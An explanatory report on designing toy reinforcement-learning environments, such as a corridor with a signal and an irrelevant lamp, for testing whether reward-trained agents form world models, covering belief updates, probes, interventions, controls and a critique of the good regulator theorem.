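# Toy environments for testing whether reward-trained agents learn world models

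## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A toy environment is a small simulated world whose rules an experimenter has written down in full. Researchers use them to study reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from a numerical reward. Because the experimenter knows every rule, they can compare what the agent has learned with everything there was to learn. They can then ask whether an agent selected only for reward learns how its world works, and whether it learns more than its task needs.

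In a maze with five places, three corridors lead out of a junction. The north corridor leads to a hall, and the hall leads to the exit. The east corridor leads to a red room and the west corridor to a blue room, both dead ends. An agent gets a reward of 1 for stepping into the exit and 0 otherwise, and after enough practice it goes north every time. Does it also learn that east leads to the red room? It probably walked there often early in training, but its reward never depended on which room was which.

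### States, actions and values

A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment, which in the maze is just the agent's position. An *action* is a choice open to the agent, such as going east. The *transition function*, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. These probabilities are all 0 or 1 in the maze, but would lie in between if the floor were slippery. The *reward* $r$ is the number the agent receives after each step, and the *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed.

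Most agents should prefer reward sooner to reward later, so researchers multiply a reward that comes $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The *Q-function* then gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

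The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going north from the junction has the value 0.9, because the reward comes one step later. Going east has the value $0.9^3 = 0.729$, because the agent must walk back out before it can head for the exit. Going west has the same value.

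*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze of this kind to show that Q-values need not determine the transition function. Because of the tie, swapping the two rooms so that east leads to the blue one leaves every Q-value in the maze the same. An agent could therefore have a perfect Q-function that contains no information about which corridor leads to which room. The two versions of the maze are a case of *value equivalence*, the relation between two models that give the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. The policy can contain even less information than the Q-function, since "north at the junction, onward in the hall, back out of any room" is enough.

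### Hidden states and belief

So far the agent can see exactly which state it is in. In a *partially observable* environment it gets only an observation $o$, which has probability $O(o \mid s)$ in state $s$, and different states can produce the same observation. The best action may then depend on the agent's whole history of observations and actions.

The standard way to condense that history is the *belief*, written $b(s)$: the probability distribution over hidden states that follows from everything observed so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the rule for updating it, which is Bayes' rule applied once per step. For a finite number of states, after action $a$ and new observation $o'$, it reads:

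$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'') \sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}$$

The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability of each state after the action, given the old belief. The factor in front of it weights each state by how well that state explains the new observation. The denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, the agent knows it is at the junction, but the floor is now slippery, so going east leads to the red room with probability 0.9 and to the blue room with probability 0.1. The agent goes east, and its colour sensor, which is right 80% of the time, reads blue. The red room gets the weight $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ and the blue room $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives a belief of about 0.69 for red and 0.31 for blue, so red is still more likely, but less so than before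 the reading.

The belief is a *sufficient statistic* for control, meaning that an agent can earn as much reward using the belief alone as it could using the full history. But the agent may not need the whole belief. In either room the right move is to go back to the junction, so an agent that never computes the probabilities 0.69 and 0.31 earns just as much. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the general point that the classical results show optimal control can run on beliefs or world models, but not whether it has to.

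### How reward shapes a policy

In *model-based* training, designers give the agent a component designed to predict the environment, and the agent uses its predictions to plan or to practise. In *model-free* training, there is no such component. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the model-free agent as learning a policy, a value function or both directly from interaction. "Model-free" describes what the designers built, so whether the trained network contains a model still has to be tested.

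A common model-free method adjusts the Q-function by gradient steps. The agent acts, notes the reward and the next state, and changes the weights $\theta$ of its network according to the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a) \right) \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The bracket is the gap between the estimate the network gave before the action and the better-informed estimate available one step later. (When the state is hidden, the history takes the place of $s$.) The transition function appears nowhere in the rule. It has an influence only through the samples, because the agent went east and ended up somewhere in particular. Other gradient methods adjust the policy itself, making actions that led to high reward more probable.

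Simulated evolution uses less of the agent's experience. The experimenter starts with a population of policies, runs each one for whole episodes, adds up its reward, copies the best with small random changes and repeats. Selection depends only on the total reward, not on which states a policy visited or which actions it took there. This report uses *reward-driven selection* for any process that keeps or strengthens policies because they score well, which includes both processes. The difference still matters, because a Q-learning agent gets a correction for every action it tries, including the bad ones, while a policy in an evolving population gets a single score.

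Researchers often measure how good a trained agent is by its *regret*, which is how far its performance falls short of the best possible performance on the same task. Nayebi uses a normalised form, $\delta = 1 - V/V^{*}$, where $V$ is the agent's probability of success and $V^{*}$ is the highest probability any policy could reach. If the best policy escapes a slippery maze within the time limit in 95% of runs and the agent escapes in 76%, then $\delta = 0.2$. When there are several tasks, a bound on average regret is weaker than the same bound on every task, because an agent with low average regret can still fail some tasks completely.

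### Three things called a world model

In the broadest sense, a world model is information about the state of an agent's environment, or about how actions change that state, that is inside the agent or recoverable from its behaviour. The literature uses the term even more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to predictive dynamics models, learned simulators, and systems that generate future observations and actions together. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher may judge it by whether it improves task performance. Two papers can therefore both report progress on "world models" without having any result in common.

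For reward-trained agents, three senses need separate names.

A *state representation* is information in the agent's internal activity about its current situation, such as which room it is in. Researchers look for one with a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict a chosen variable from that activity.

A *recoverable transition function* is a set of facts about what actions do that an outsider can work out from the agent's behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the term in this sense in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function with bounded error, and they obtain it from the policy alone by giving the agent either-or goals and noting which alternative it pursues. They claim only that the policy encodes the model, because their proof does not show that the agent plans with it.

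A *model in use* is an internal model that the agent relies on to make its choices. An agent with one would choose a corridor based on an internal prediction of where each corridor leads. The usual test is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the agent's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. A model in use need not be a separate part of the agent. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which one can query for simulated futures, from implicit ones, which are built into a representation or a policy and cannot be queried this way.

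The most careful definition of a state representation comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They start from a world $W$, an observation function $\alpha$ that turns the world into input data $X$, and a network $f$ that turns the input into an output $Y$. They cut the network in the middle, so that $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, with $f_1$ leading from the input to the internal activity $Z$ and $f_2$ from there to the output. The world model $M$ is a simplified picture of the world. The network contains it if there are functions $\varphi$, from the world to the picture, and $g$, from the internal activity to the picture, such that

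$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

So reading the picture out of the network gives the same answer as looking at the world directly. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance (typically linear ones for $g$). Without that restriction the definition would exclude nothing, since one could take any $g$ and declare the result a world model. In practice the equality only has to hold approximately.

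Li and colleagues then add conditions that exclude trivial cases and say how much a model explains:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have read it straight from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output that varies.
- It is *local* if it holds only for some part of the world's possible states.

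The "learned" condition requires more than a successful probe. Suppose the agent moves north, south, east or west, never bumps into a wall and always starts from the same square. Its position is then determined by the sum of its past moves, which is a linear function of the action history. Finding the position in the network's activity with a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the network had to work it out. If the agent instead turns left and right relative to its own heading, position is no longer linear in the action history, so the same probe result is stronger evidence of learning.

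The definition has two limits. It covers only state representations, because Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. It also concerns only the inside of a network, so behaviour alone does not count. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game. The method of Richens and colleagues would count even a gigantic table of goals and actions, because it works on any sufficiently competent policy, however it is built. Conversely, if an agent represents its world well but plans badly, probes may find a model that querying its policy misses.

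### What a task leaves unused

*Unused structure* means facts about the environment that an agent could ignore without losing any reward on its training tasks. In the maze, the fact that east leads to the red room is unused structure. If we add a second training task, "reach the red room", that fact becomes necessary. If every place in the maze is a goal in turn, hardly anything about the layout remains unused. The maze is the same in all three cases, so the claim that an agent "learned more than its task needs" has no meaning until we list the training tasks. Nayebi makes the same point in theoretical terms, that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

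A clean test of whether agents learn structure they don't use needs a variable that reward doesn't depend on, even indirectly. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, and rewarded them only for bringing the fingertip to one of four positions. From the agents' Q-values they extracted a model good enough to plan for target velocities, which had never been part of any reward. But velocity still affected reward indirectly, because an arm's current velocity determines where its fingertip will be next, and an agent that ignored velocity would miss its targets.

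The pressure on an agent to learn where each corridor leads also depends on the learning method. Suppose the maze gives an extra reward of 0.1 for entering the blue room. Going north is still the best policy, with a value of 0.9 against $0.1 + 0.729 = 0.829$ for going west first, so the agent can still ignore where west leads without losing reward. But an accurate Q-function now assigns 0.829 to west and 0.729 to east, and anyone who knows the rewards can infer from these values which corridor leads to the blue room. An agent trained on Q-values would be under pressure to get them right, at least while it keeps trying both corridors. A policy produced by simulated evolution would be under much less pressure to distinguish the corridors, perhaps none once the population always goes north.

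### Why prediction is a different case

Many of the best-known findings about internal world models concern networks trained to predict. The examples that Li and colleagues discuss include a network trained on sequences of Othello moves, whose internal activity contained the state of the board, and language models with representations of place and time. It would be a mistake to assume that these findings also hold for agents trained on reward.

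In the same maze, a network trained to predict the next observation must predict red after "east" and blue after "west". If it confuses the rooms, its error goes up, and training corrects it. An agent trained to reach the exit loses no reward for the same confusion. A prediction target contains detail about whatever appears in the data, while a reward is one number per step and is often zero for long stretches. A Q-function also predicts, but only future reward.

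The data also differ, because a prediction network usually learns from a fixed dataset, whereas an agent's own choices determine what it sees next. Once the maze agent settles on going north, it stops collecting evidence about the other corridors. But it has tried actions and seen their consequences, which a network trained only on records of other people's games has not done. Either kind of training could therefore be more likely to produce a world model, and we can infer little about one from results on the other. A language model trained first on text and later with reward has had both kinds of training, so finding a world model inside it does not by itself show which phase produced it.

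### Three answers

One answer, from Richens and colleagues, is that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its actions change the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the claim to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state.

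A rival answer is that training on reward preserves the distinctions that affect the score and does nothing to preserve others. Consistent with this, Lambrechts and colleagues report that as their networks learned, their memory came to hold less information about variables irrelevant to control.

According to the remaining answer, the result depends on the training conditions, so the same learning method can produce a world model in one environment and a set of stored responses in another. The LessWrong essay *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* argues that the pressure to model the world begins when an agent regularly meets situations too different from any it has a stored response for.

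## How a test environment is built

A corridor with a lamp works better than the maze for testing surplus knowledge, which is knowledge the task doesn't need. The maze is too simple because the agent always sees where it is and nothing changes unless the agent moves.

A panel at the start of a corridor shows a signal, left or right. The agent walks three steps to a junction, where it can no longer see the panel, and turns. Turning in the direction of the signal earns a reward of 1, and turning the other way earns 0. The agent also sees a lamp at the start, either lit or dark, and then loses sight of it. The lamp switches between lit and dark with probability 0.1 at every step and never affects the reward.

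Without the lamp, this is a short version of the T-Maze, a common test of memory. Lambrechts and colleagues used T-Mazes with corridors of length 50 and 100, a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and a penalty of 0.1 for bumping into a wall.

### Writing down the world

The experimenter first specifies everything that can exist and happen:

- The *states* are the combinations of position (the start, two corridor cells and the junction), signal, lamp, and one more variable, a circle or a square painted on the wall at the start. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states, plus the end rooms behind the two turns.
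- The *actions* are forward, left and right. Only forward moves the agent in the corridor, and only left and right move it at the junction.
- The *transition function* moves the agent, leaves the signal and the shape alone, and flips the lamp with probability 0.1.
- The *observations* at the start are the signal, the shape and the lamp. After that the agent sees only what kind of cell it is in, until it reaches an end room, where the shape and the lamp come back into view.
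- The *reward* is 1 for the correct turn and 0 for everything else.

The agent needs the signal to earn reward. The shape is useless during training, but a later task will reward turning left after a circle and right after a square, which gives the agent a chance to use knowledge it didn't need in training. The lamp is an *irrelevant variable*, a part of the state that never affects reward or the best action. It tests whether a network keeps track of something that changes out of sight.

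At the start of each episode, the environment chooses the signal, the shape and the lamp's first state independently, with every option equally likely. If the lamp always started lit, the correct belief about it would depend only on the number of steps taken, and a network that just counted steps would seem to be tracking the lamp.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language-model agents. In one of its games, the agent repeatedly guesses a number between 1 and 1,000, and the target always comes from a small hidden set, such as 137 and 793. The researchers can separately change the size of the set, the hints in the prompt and the feedback after each game, so they know what there was to discover and how hard it was to find.

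The experimenter also needs to know the best and worst scores to expect. In the corridor, the best policy remembers the signal, walks forward three times and turns accordingly. It succeeds every time and needs one *bit* of memory, enough to store the answer to one yes-or-no question. A policy that ignores the signal succeeds half the time.

In less obvious worlds, the best score has to be computed. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, built tasks around a hidden machine with a handful of states. Each step emits a symbol that moves the machine to a new state. With probability $c$ the agent picks the symbol, and otherwise it is random. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. Working backwards from the end gives the best possible success rate $V(q, n)$ from state $q$ with $n$ steps left:

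$$V(q,n) = c \max_a V(\delta(q,a), n-1) + (1-c)\, \operatorname{mean}_a V(\delta(q,a), n-1)$$

Here $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and $V(q,0)$ is 1 if $q$ is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Take the task of ending with an even number of 1s, with $c = 0.5$. An agent that controls the last symbol can always make the count even, and one that doesn't will succeed half the time, so the best success rate is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the best rate. Agents that Allchin trained with a deliberately weak method scored 0.66 on this scale, no better than random play. Allchin also discards tasks that random play solves, because an agent can do well on them without learning anything.

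### Computing the true belief

Once the rules are fixed, Bayes' rule gives the correct belief at every step. The signal and the shape never change, so the belief about them stays at certainty. The lamp is different. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it is lit $k$ steps after the agent saw it lit. It is lit at the next step if it was lit and didn't flip, or was dark and did:

$$p_{k+1} = 0.9\,p_k + 0.1\,(1 - p_k) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p_k$$

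The belief starts at $p_0 = 1$ and falls to 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756 over the three steps to the junction. If the agent saw the lamp dark, it starts at 0 and rises to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244. In general $p_k = 0.5 \pm 0.5 \times 0.8^k$, so the belief moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5 at every step.

This formula also limits how long the corridor can be. After ten steps the belief is down to 0.554, so even a perfect model could guess the lamp's state only slightly better than chance. Finding no trace of the lamp's current state in the agent at that point would tell a researcher almost nothing about the agent. After three steps, a perfect model would still have enough information about the lamp for the test to be useful.

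Exact calculation works here because there are only 32 states before the turn. For worlds with continuous positions, Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the belief with a particle filter, which represents it as a set of sample states and updates the set after every observation.

### Training the agent

The agent needs some form of memory, which usually means a *recurrent network*. Such a network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, from one step to the next, and updates it using the last action and the new observation:

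$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}; a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The belief and the hidden state have updates of the same form, and Lambrechts and colleagues give this as their reason for looking for beliefs in the hidden state. But the training does not use beliefs.

Poor exploration can spoil the experiment. An agent that moves at random will rarely reach the end of a 50-cell corridor, so it will rarely see a reward, though the problem is minor in a three-step corridor. Lambrechts and colleagues made half of the exploratory moves go towards the junction, since they weren't studying exploration.

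The experimenter should train several networks from different random starting weights and keep a copy of each network from before training. Deciding in advance which version of the network to examine also helps. Allchin always uses the final version after a fixed amount of training, which removes the temptation to pick the version with the most interesting result.

### What to measure

A probe is the most direct measure. For the signal, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a perfect probe reaches 1. For the lamp at the junction, the ceiling is 0.756, because nobody who has lost sight of the lamp can do better. Raw accuracies for the two variables are therefore not comparable. Allchin rescales accuracy by the room between the baseline and 1, which is right for a hidden state that the history fully determines. For the lamp, the true ceiling has to replace the 1:

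$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

A lamp probe with an accuracy of 0.70 has a recovery of $0.20 / 0.256 \approx 0.78$, so it captures most of the achievable gain in accuracy. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that training put it there or that the agent uses it.

A network might also store only that the lamp was lit at the start and never update it. A probe trained only at the junction would still output the correct belief of 0.756, because the probe itself can learn to map the stored bit to that number. A stricter test is to fit one linear probe to all the steps and check whether its output goes from 0.9 to 0.82 to 0.756. A constant bit and a separate step counter wouldn't be enough to pass, because the belief depends on their product, which a linear probe can't compute.

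*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the hidden state $H$ and the belief $B$, treated as discrete, it is

$$I(H;B) = \sum_{h,b} p(h,b) \log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information is 0 if two variables are independent, and it picks up any kind of dependence, including forms that a linear probe would miss. But researchers have to estimate it. Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network to find a lower bound, and in the T-Maze they could check how tight it was. With a corridor of length 50, the best policy visits 102 states equally often, so a network could have at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits of information. Their estimates for the best agents were about 6.5 bits.

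The amount of mutual information depends on the variable chosen. At the junction, a network that remembers the lamp's first state has one bit of information about the *belief*, which is either 0.756 or 0.244, but only about 0.2 bits about the *lamp*, which may have flipped since. A paper that confused the two would be off by a factor of five. Like probe accuracy, mutual information doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

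*Extracting a model from choices* requires no access to the network's activity. Suppose the agent takes goals as part of its input. At the junction, the experimenter lets it choose between a prize if the lamp is lit and a prize with a known probability $q$. An agent that saw the lamp lit and has the correct belief will prefer the lamp when $q$ is below 0.756 and the other prize when $q$ is above it. The value of $q$ at which the preference switches therefore reveals the agent's belief. This would show that the agent has a recoverable transition function in the sense of Richens and colleagues, or at least the part of one that concerns the lamp, but not where or how the network computes it.

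The measure is hard to apply to an irrelevant variable, such as the lamp. An agent trained only to follow the signal has never seen a bet about the lamp, so its response will be arbitrary. Training it on such bets makes the lamp affect reward, so the lamp is no longer irrelevant. A compromise is to train the agent on bets about other hidden objects and keep the lamp for the test. The plain corridor agent's choices show only which turn it makes after each signal.

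An *intervention* tests whether an agent uses a model. The experimenter finds the direction in the network's activity that distinguishes "left" from "right", pushes the activity along it in an episode whose signal was left, and checks whether the agent now turns right. Large edits can alter behaviour regardless of what information they target, so each edit needs a comparison with a random edit of the same size. In one set of agents that Allchin examined, random edits produced the predicted action in up to 21% of cases. If the turn follows the edited signal much more often than that, the agent relies on the stored information. An edit that changes only the lamp information should not affect the turn, so this test can't show whether the network has a lamp model.

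*Performance on new goals* can test whether the agent remembers the shape. After training, the experimenter starts rewarding left turns after a circle and right turns after a square. If the whole network keeps learning, it can learn to remember the shape at this stage, so success is weak evidence that it did so before. A better test freezes the recurrent part and retrains only the layers that turn its activity into actions. Success well above 50% then shows that information about the shape was still available at the junction, although the original task never required it.

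Failure is harder to interpret, because the test setup can cause it. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested models trained on prediction that plan routes between two rooms joined by a door. In early runs, a probe recovered the agent's position almost perfectly, with $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) at 0.99, but planning did worse than random because the test images differed slightly from the training images. In another comparison, Singh changed only how the goals were constructed, keeping the same weights, planner and fifty test episodes, and success fell from 84% to 8%. Each model came from a single training run, but missing knowledge can't explain a drop that large on the same episodes.

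An agent can also fail at a new goal because it never collected the information it needed. In the corridor, everything is visible at the start, but if the agent had to look up to see the lamp, it would fail in the same way whether it never looked or looked and then forgot. Mittal and colleagues separate these causes by having one agent play the first few tasks and a second agent inherit the full history and play the rest. Swapping only the first agent shows which agents gather better information, and swapping only the second shows which make better use of it.

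### Controls

The most important control is the same network before training. A recurrent network with random weights already retains some of its past input, because each hidden state depends on the one before, so three steps of memory are not evidence of learning. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested this on a task much like the corridor. The agent sees a one-bit cue at the first step, then only zeros, and has to report the cue at the end. The researchers froze the recurrent units at their random starting weights and trained only the layers around them. With gated recurrent units, the frozen and fully trained versions both recalled the cue perfectly for up to 128 steps. With linear recurrent units, the frozen version reached 256 steps and the trained version reached 512.

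A network can reproduce even the fading of the lamp belief without any reward training. In a linear recurrent unit, a component of the hidden state shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. If that factor happens to be 0.8, the component shrinks at exactly the rate at which the correct lamp belief approaches 0.5, and a probe will output 0.9, 0.82, 0.756. One way to control for this is to train a second group of agents with a lamp that flips with probability 0.3, for which the factor is 0.4. If training taught the networks about the lamp, the two groups should differ.

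Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, show how much the untrained baseline can matter. They trained recurrent networks to predict future reward in two tasks modelled on experiments with mice, in which an odour precedes a drop of liquid by a variable delay. After training, a linear readout of the networks explained 61% of the variance in the true beliefs in one task and 67% in the other. Before training, it already explained 38% and 41%, well over half of the final figures. The networks' dynamics distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly. The true belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, a property found in every trained network but not in the untrained ones.

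*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists useful baselines besides fully random weights, including networks with only one block of weights reset and networks partway through training. In the corridor, resetting only the recurrent weights would show whether the lamp information depends on what those weights learned.

A second control is a network trained on *shuffled reward*. The experimenter runs the same training but randomly redistributes the final rewards among the episodes, so they no longer depend on whether the turn matched the signal. The weights still change, but the reward contains no information about the task. If lamp information also increases in this network, the increase comes from training in general and not from learning to follow the signal. The two agents will behave differently, which can itself change what a probe finds, so a fair comparison feeds the same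 recorded episodes through every network.

A network trained to predict its next observation shows what the same architecture can learn when tracking the lamp helps with the training task. The lamp comes back into view in the end room so that tracking it improves prediction. If it stayed hidden, tracking it would help this network no more than it helps the reward-trained agent. After a lit start, the best prediction is that the lamp will be lit with probability 0.705 four steps later, and the network can make this prediction only by remembering the first reading. The lamp reappears after the last decision, so it remains useless for reward.

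A result from Allchin shows why both networks must get the same observations. In a counting task with five hidden states, an extra channel identified the true state 10% of the time and showed noise otherwise. Probe accuracy was 0.14 above its baseline when the channel was pure noise, 0.38 above when it was informative, and 0.47 above when the agent also had to predict the channel. Most of the gain came from the observations, not the prediction training. If only the predictor saw the lamp reappear, we couldn't tell the two effects apart.

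If the prediction network also fails to track the lamp, the architecture may be too weak. Allchin checks this directly by training the same kind of network with the true hidden state supplied as the answer. The gated recurrent networks reached 100% accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so when they later failed under reward, they had the capacity to track the state but hadn't learned to.

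The last control keeps the panel, the shape and the lamp visible throughout the corridor. An agent that succeeds here but fails in the normal corridor has a memory problem. If it fails in both, something more basic is wrong, such as the exploration or the learning rate. This control also gives a baseline for the probes, which should decode the lamp's state easily because it is part of the current input. Any drop in their accuracy in the normal corridor shows how much information the network loses when it has to remember the lamp.

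### When the lamp and the reward are linked by accident

All of this assumes that the lamp gives the agent no information about the signal. Suppose a bug makes the lamp start lit in 80% of episodes with a left signal and dark in 80% of those with a right signal. The best policy doesn't change, and an agent that follows the signal still succeeds every time, but the test no longer works.

The first problem is that a probe can guess the lamp better than chance even when the network remembers the signal but has forgotten the lamp. At the junction, the guess is right with probability $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.65$, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.756 for perfect tracking. By the recovery formula, the network appears to retain 60% of the available lamp information, although it retains none.

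Remembering the lamp's initial state also starts to earn the agent reward. A policy that turns left whenever the lamp started lit succeeds 80% of the time, so early in training, before the agent has worked out the signal, reward will strengthen any memory of the lamp. That memory may persist after the agent no longer needs it. A researcher would then report that the agent had learned about an irrelevant variable, even though the variable was relevant for part of training.

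Even without a bug, the lamp and the signal can be correlated by chance if the training set is small. With 20 stored starting layouts, there is about a 12% chance that they match in at least 14 or differ in at least 14. The remedy is to draw a new start for every episode and to run the final tests on equal numbers of all eight combinations of signal, shape and lamp. The experimenter can also fit the lamp probe on left-signal episodes alone, where remembering the signal can't help distinguish one lamp reading from the other.

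A designer can also vary how often the lamp and the signal agree. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) did something similar with artificial text, using datasets in which a planted property was unrelated to the correct answer, partly explained it or fully explained it. In the corridor, training separate agents with the lamp and the signal agreeing in 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% of episodes would show how relevant the lamp must be before reward-driven selection preserves information about it.

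The table assumes that the experimenter has ruled out such a link, except where it says otherwise.

| Result in the corridor | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The agent turns correctly half the time, and a probe can't find the signal | The agent hasn't learned the task, so the test says nothing about surplus knowledge |
| The agent turns correctly half the time, but a probe finds the signal | The information is present and the policy fails to exploit it |
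| The agent always turns correctly; probes find the signal but not the lamp, though they find the lamp in the prediction-trained network | Reward training kept what it needed and did not keep the lamp in a form the probe can read |
| The same, but probes can't find the lamp in the prediction-trained network either | None about reward, because the architecture or the probe may be too weak |
| A probe finds the lamp equally well before and after training | The network retains the lamp because of how it is built, and not because of anything it learned |
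| A probe finds the lamp better than in the untrained and shuffled-reward networks | Learning the task increased the information about the lamp, but the agent may not use it |
| One probe reads 0.9, 0.82, 0.756, and the values fall faster in agents trained with a faster-flipping lamp | Training produced a state representation that follows the lamp's actual behaviour |
| An agent trained on other bets switches its preference at $q = 0.756$ | The agent's behaviour contains the correct belief about the lamp, wherever the network computes it |
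| Editing the stored signal reverses the turn, and random edits of the same size don't | The agent uses its memory of the signal |
| Editing the stored lamp changes the turn | The network mixes the lamp with the signal, or the two were linked in training |
| With its recurrent part frozen, the agent learns the shape task better than an untrained network does | Training on the signal left usable information about the shape, which the original task never needed |
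| The agent fails the shape task, though a probe finds the shape | The information is there but the new policy doesn't reach it, so the failure doesn't show ignorance |

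## The claim that good control requires a model

If good performance required a model, a researcher could skip most of the corridor tests, because a high score would already show that the agent had one. The best-known argument for this requirement comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must model it. They concluded that the brain must model its environment, but their proof supports a much weaker claim.

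### The theorem of 1970

The theorem concerns three random variables. The *system* $S$ takes a state $s$ with probability $p(s)$. The *regulator* $R$ sees that state and responds with an action, according to a rule $p(r \mid s)$. State and action together determine the *outcome*, $Z = \psi(R, S)$. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

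$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. Conant and Ashby also considered numerical error as a measure, but preferred entropy because it works for outcomes without a numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

One example is a room with a heater and an air conditioner that switches itself off at 20 degrees. The weather is cold half the time, mild a quarter of the time and hot a quarter of the time. The table shows the resulting room temperature.

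| Action | Cold (0.5) | Mild (0.25) | Hot (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Run the air conditioner | 15 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the regulator does nothing in mild weather and runs the air conditioner in hot weather. In cold weather it runs the heater 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The room is then at 15 degrees for 10% of the time and at 20 degrees for the rest, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. Running the heater 90% of the time in cold weather lowers the entropy to 0.29 bits, and running it every time lowers the entropy to 0.

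The same step works for any table. Suppose that in some state the regulator randomises between two actions with different outcomes, whose overall probabilities are $p \geq q$. Now shift a probability $\Delta$ from the action with the rarer outcome to the other. The entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\Delta} = \log_2 \frac{q - \Delta}{p + \Delta}$$

which is negative for any $\Delta$ above 0, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome. In mild weather, doing nothing and running the air conditioner both give 20 degrees, so tossing a coin between them does no harm. Conant and Ashby call this kind of randomness unnecessary complexity. Without it, every state has exactly one action: heater when cold, nothing when mild, air conditioner when hot. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a function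 of the system's state, $R = h(S)$.

### Why the title claims too much

The regulator that tosses a coin in mild weather is optimal, but Conant and Ashby concede that it isn't a model in their sense. It is therefore a counterexample to the title of their paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System."

A bigger problem is that a function can ignore its input. In a climate with no cold weather, a regulator that runs the air conditioner all the time keeps the room at 20 degrees every day. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so it meets the theorem's condition, but nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching it. At the other extreme, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a regulator that merely copied the state of a very complicated system would also count as a model.

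The proof also assumes that the regulator is given the true state. An agent that sees only part of its world has to infer the state first, and one would expect a model to help with that. This may be part of why Li and colleagues say that the theorem relies on premises unlikely to hold in real settings.

An outcome can also have low entropy and still be bad. In the warm climate, heating in mild weather and doing nothing in hot weather keeps the room at exactly 25 degrees, which scores as well as keeping it at 20. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so it counts as good under the theorem. According to a reply in the same thread, one can construct a variable whose entropy falls as utility rises, but the 1970 proof doesn't cover that construction.

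Recent papers still use the strong reading. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) describes the theorem as showing that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system, although the proof doesn't involve approximations. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation needs an internal model and gives the thermostat as an example. But Conant and Ashby set thermostat-like devices aside as inferior, because a device that reacts to the room's temperature can act only after the temperature has drifted.

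### Wentworth's repair

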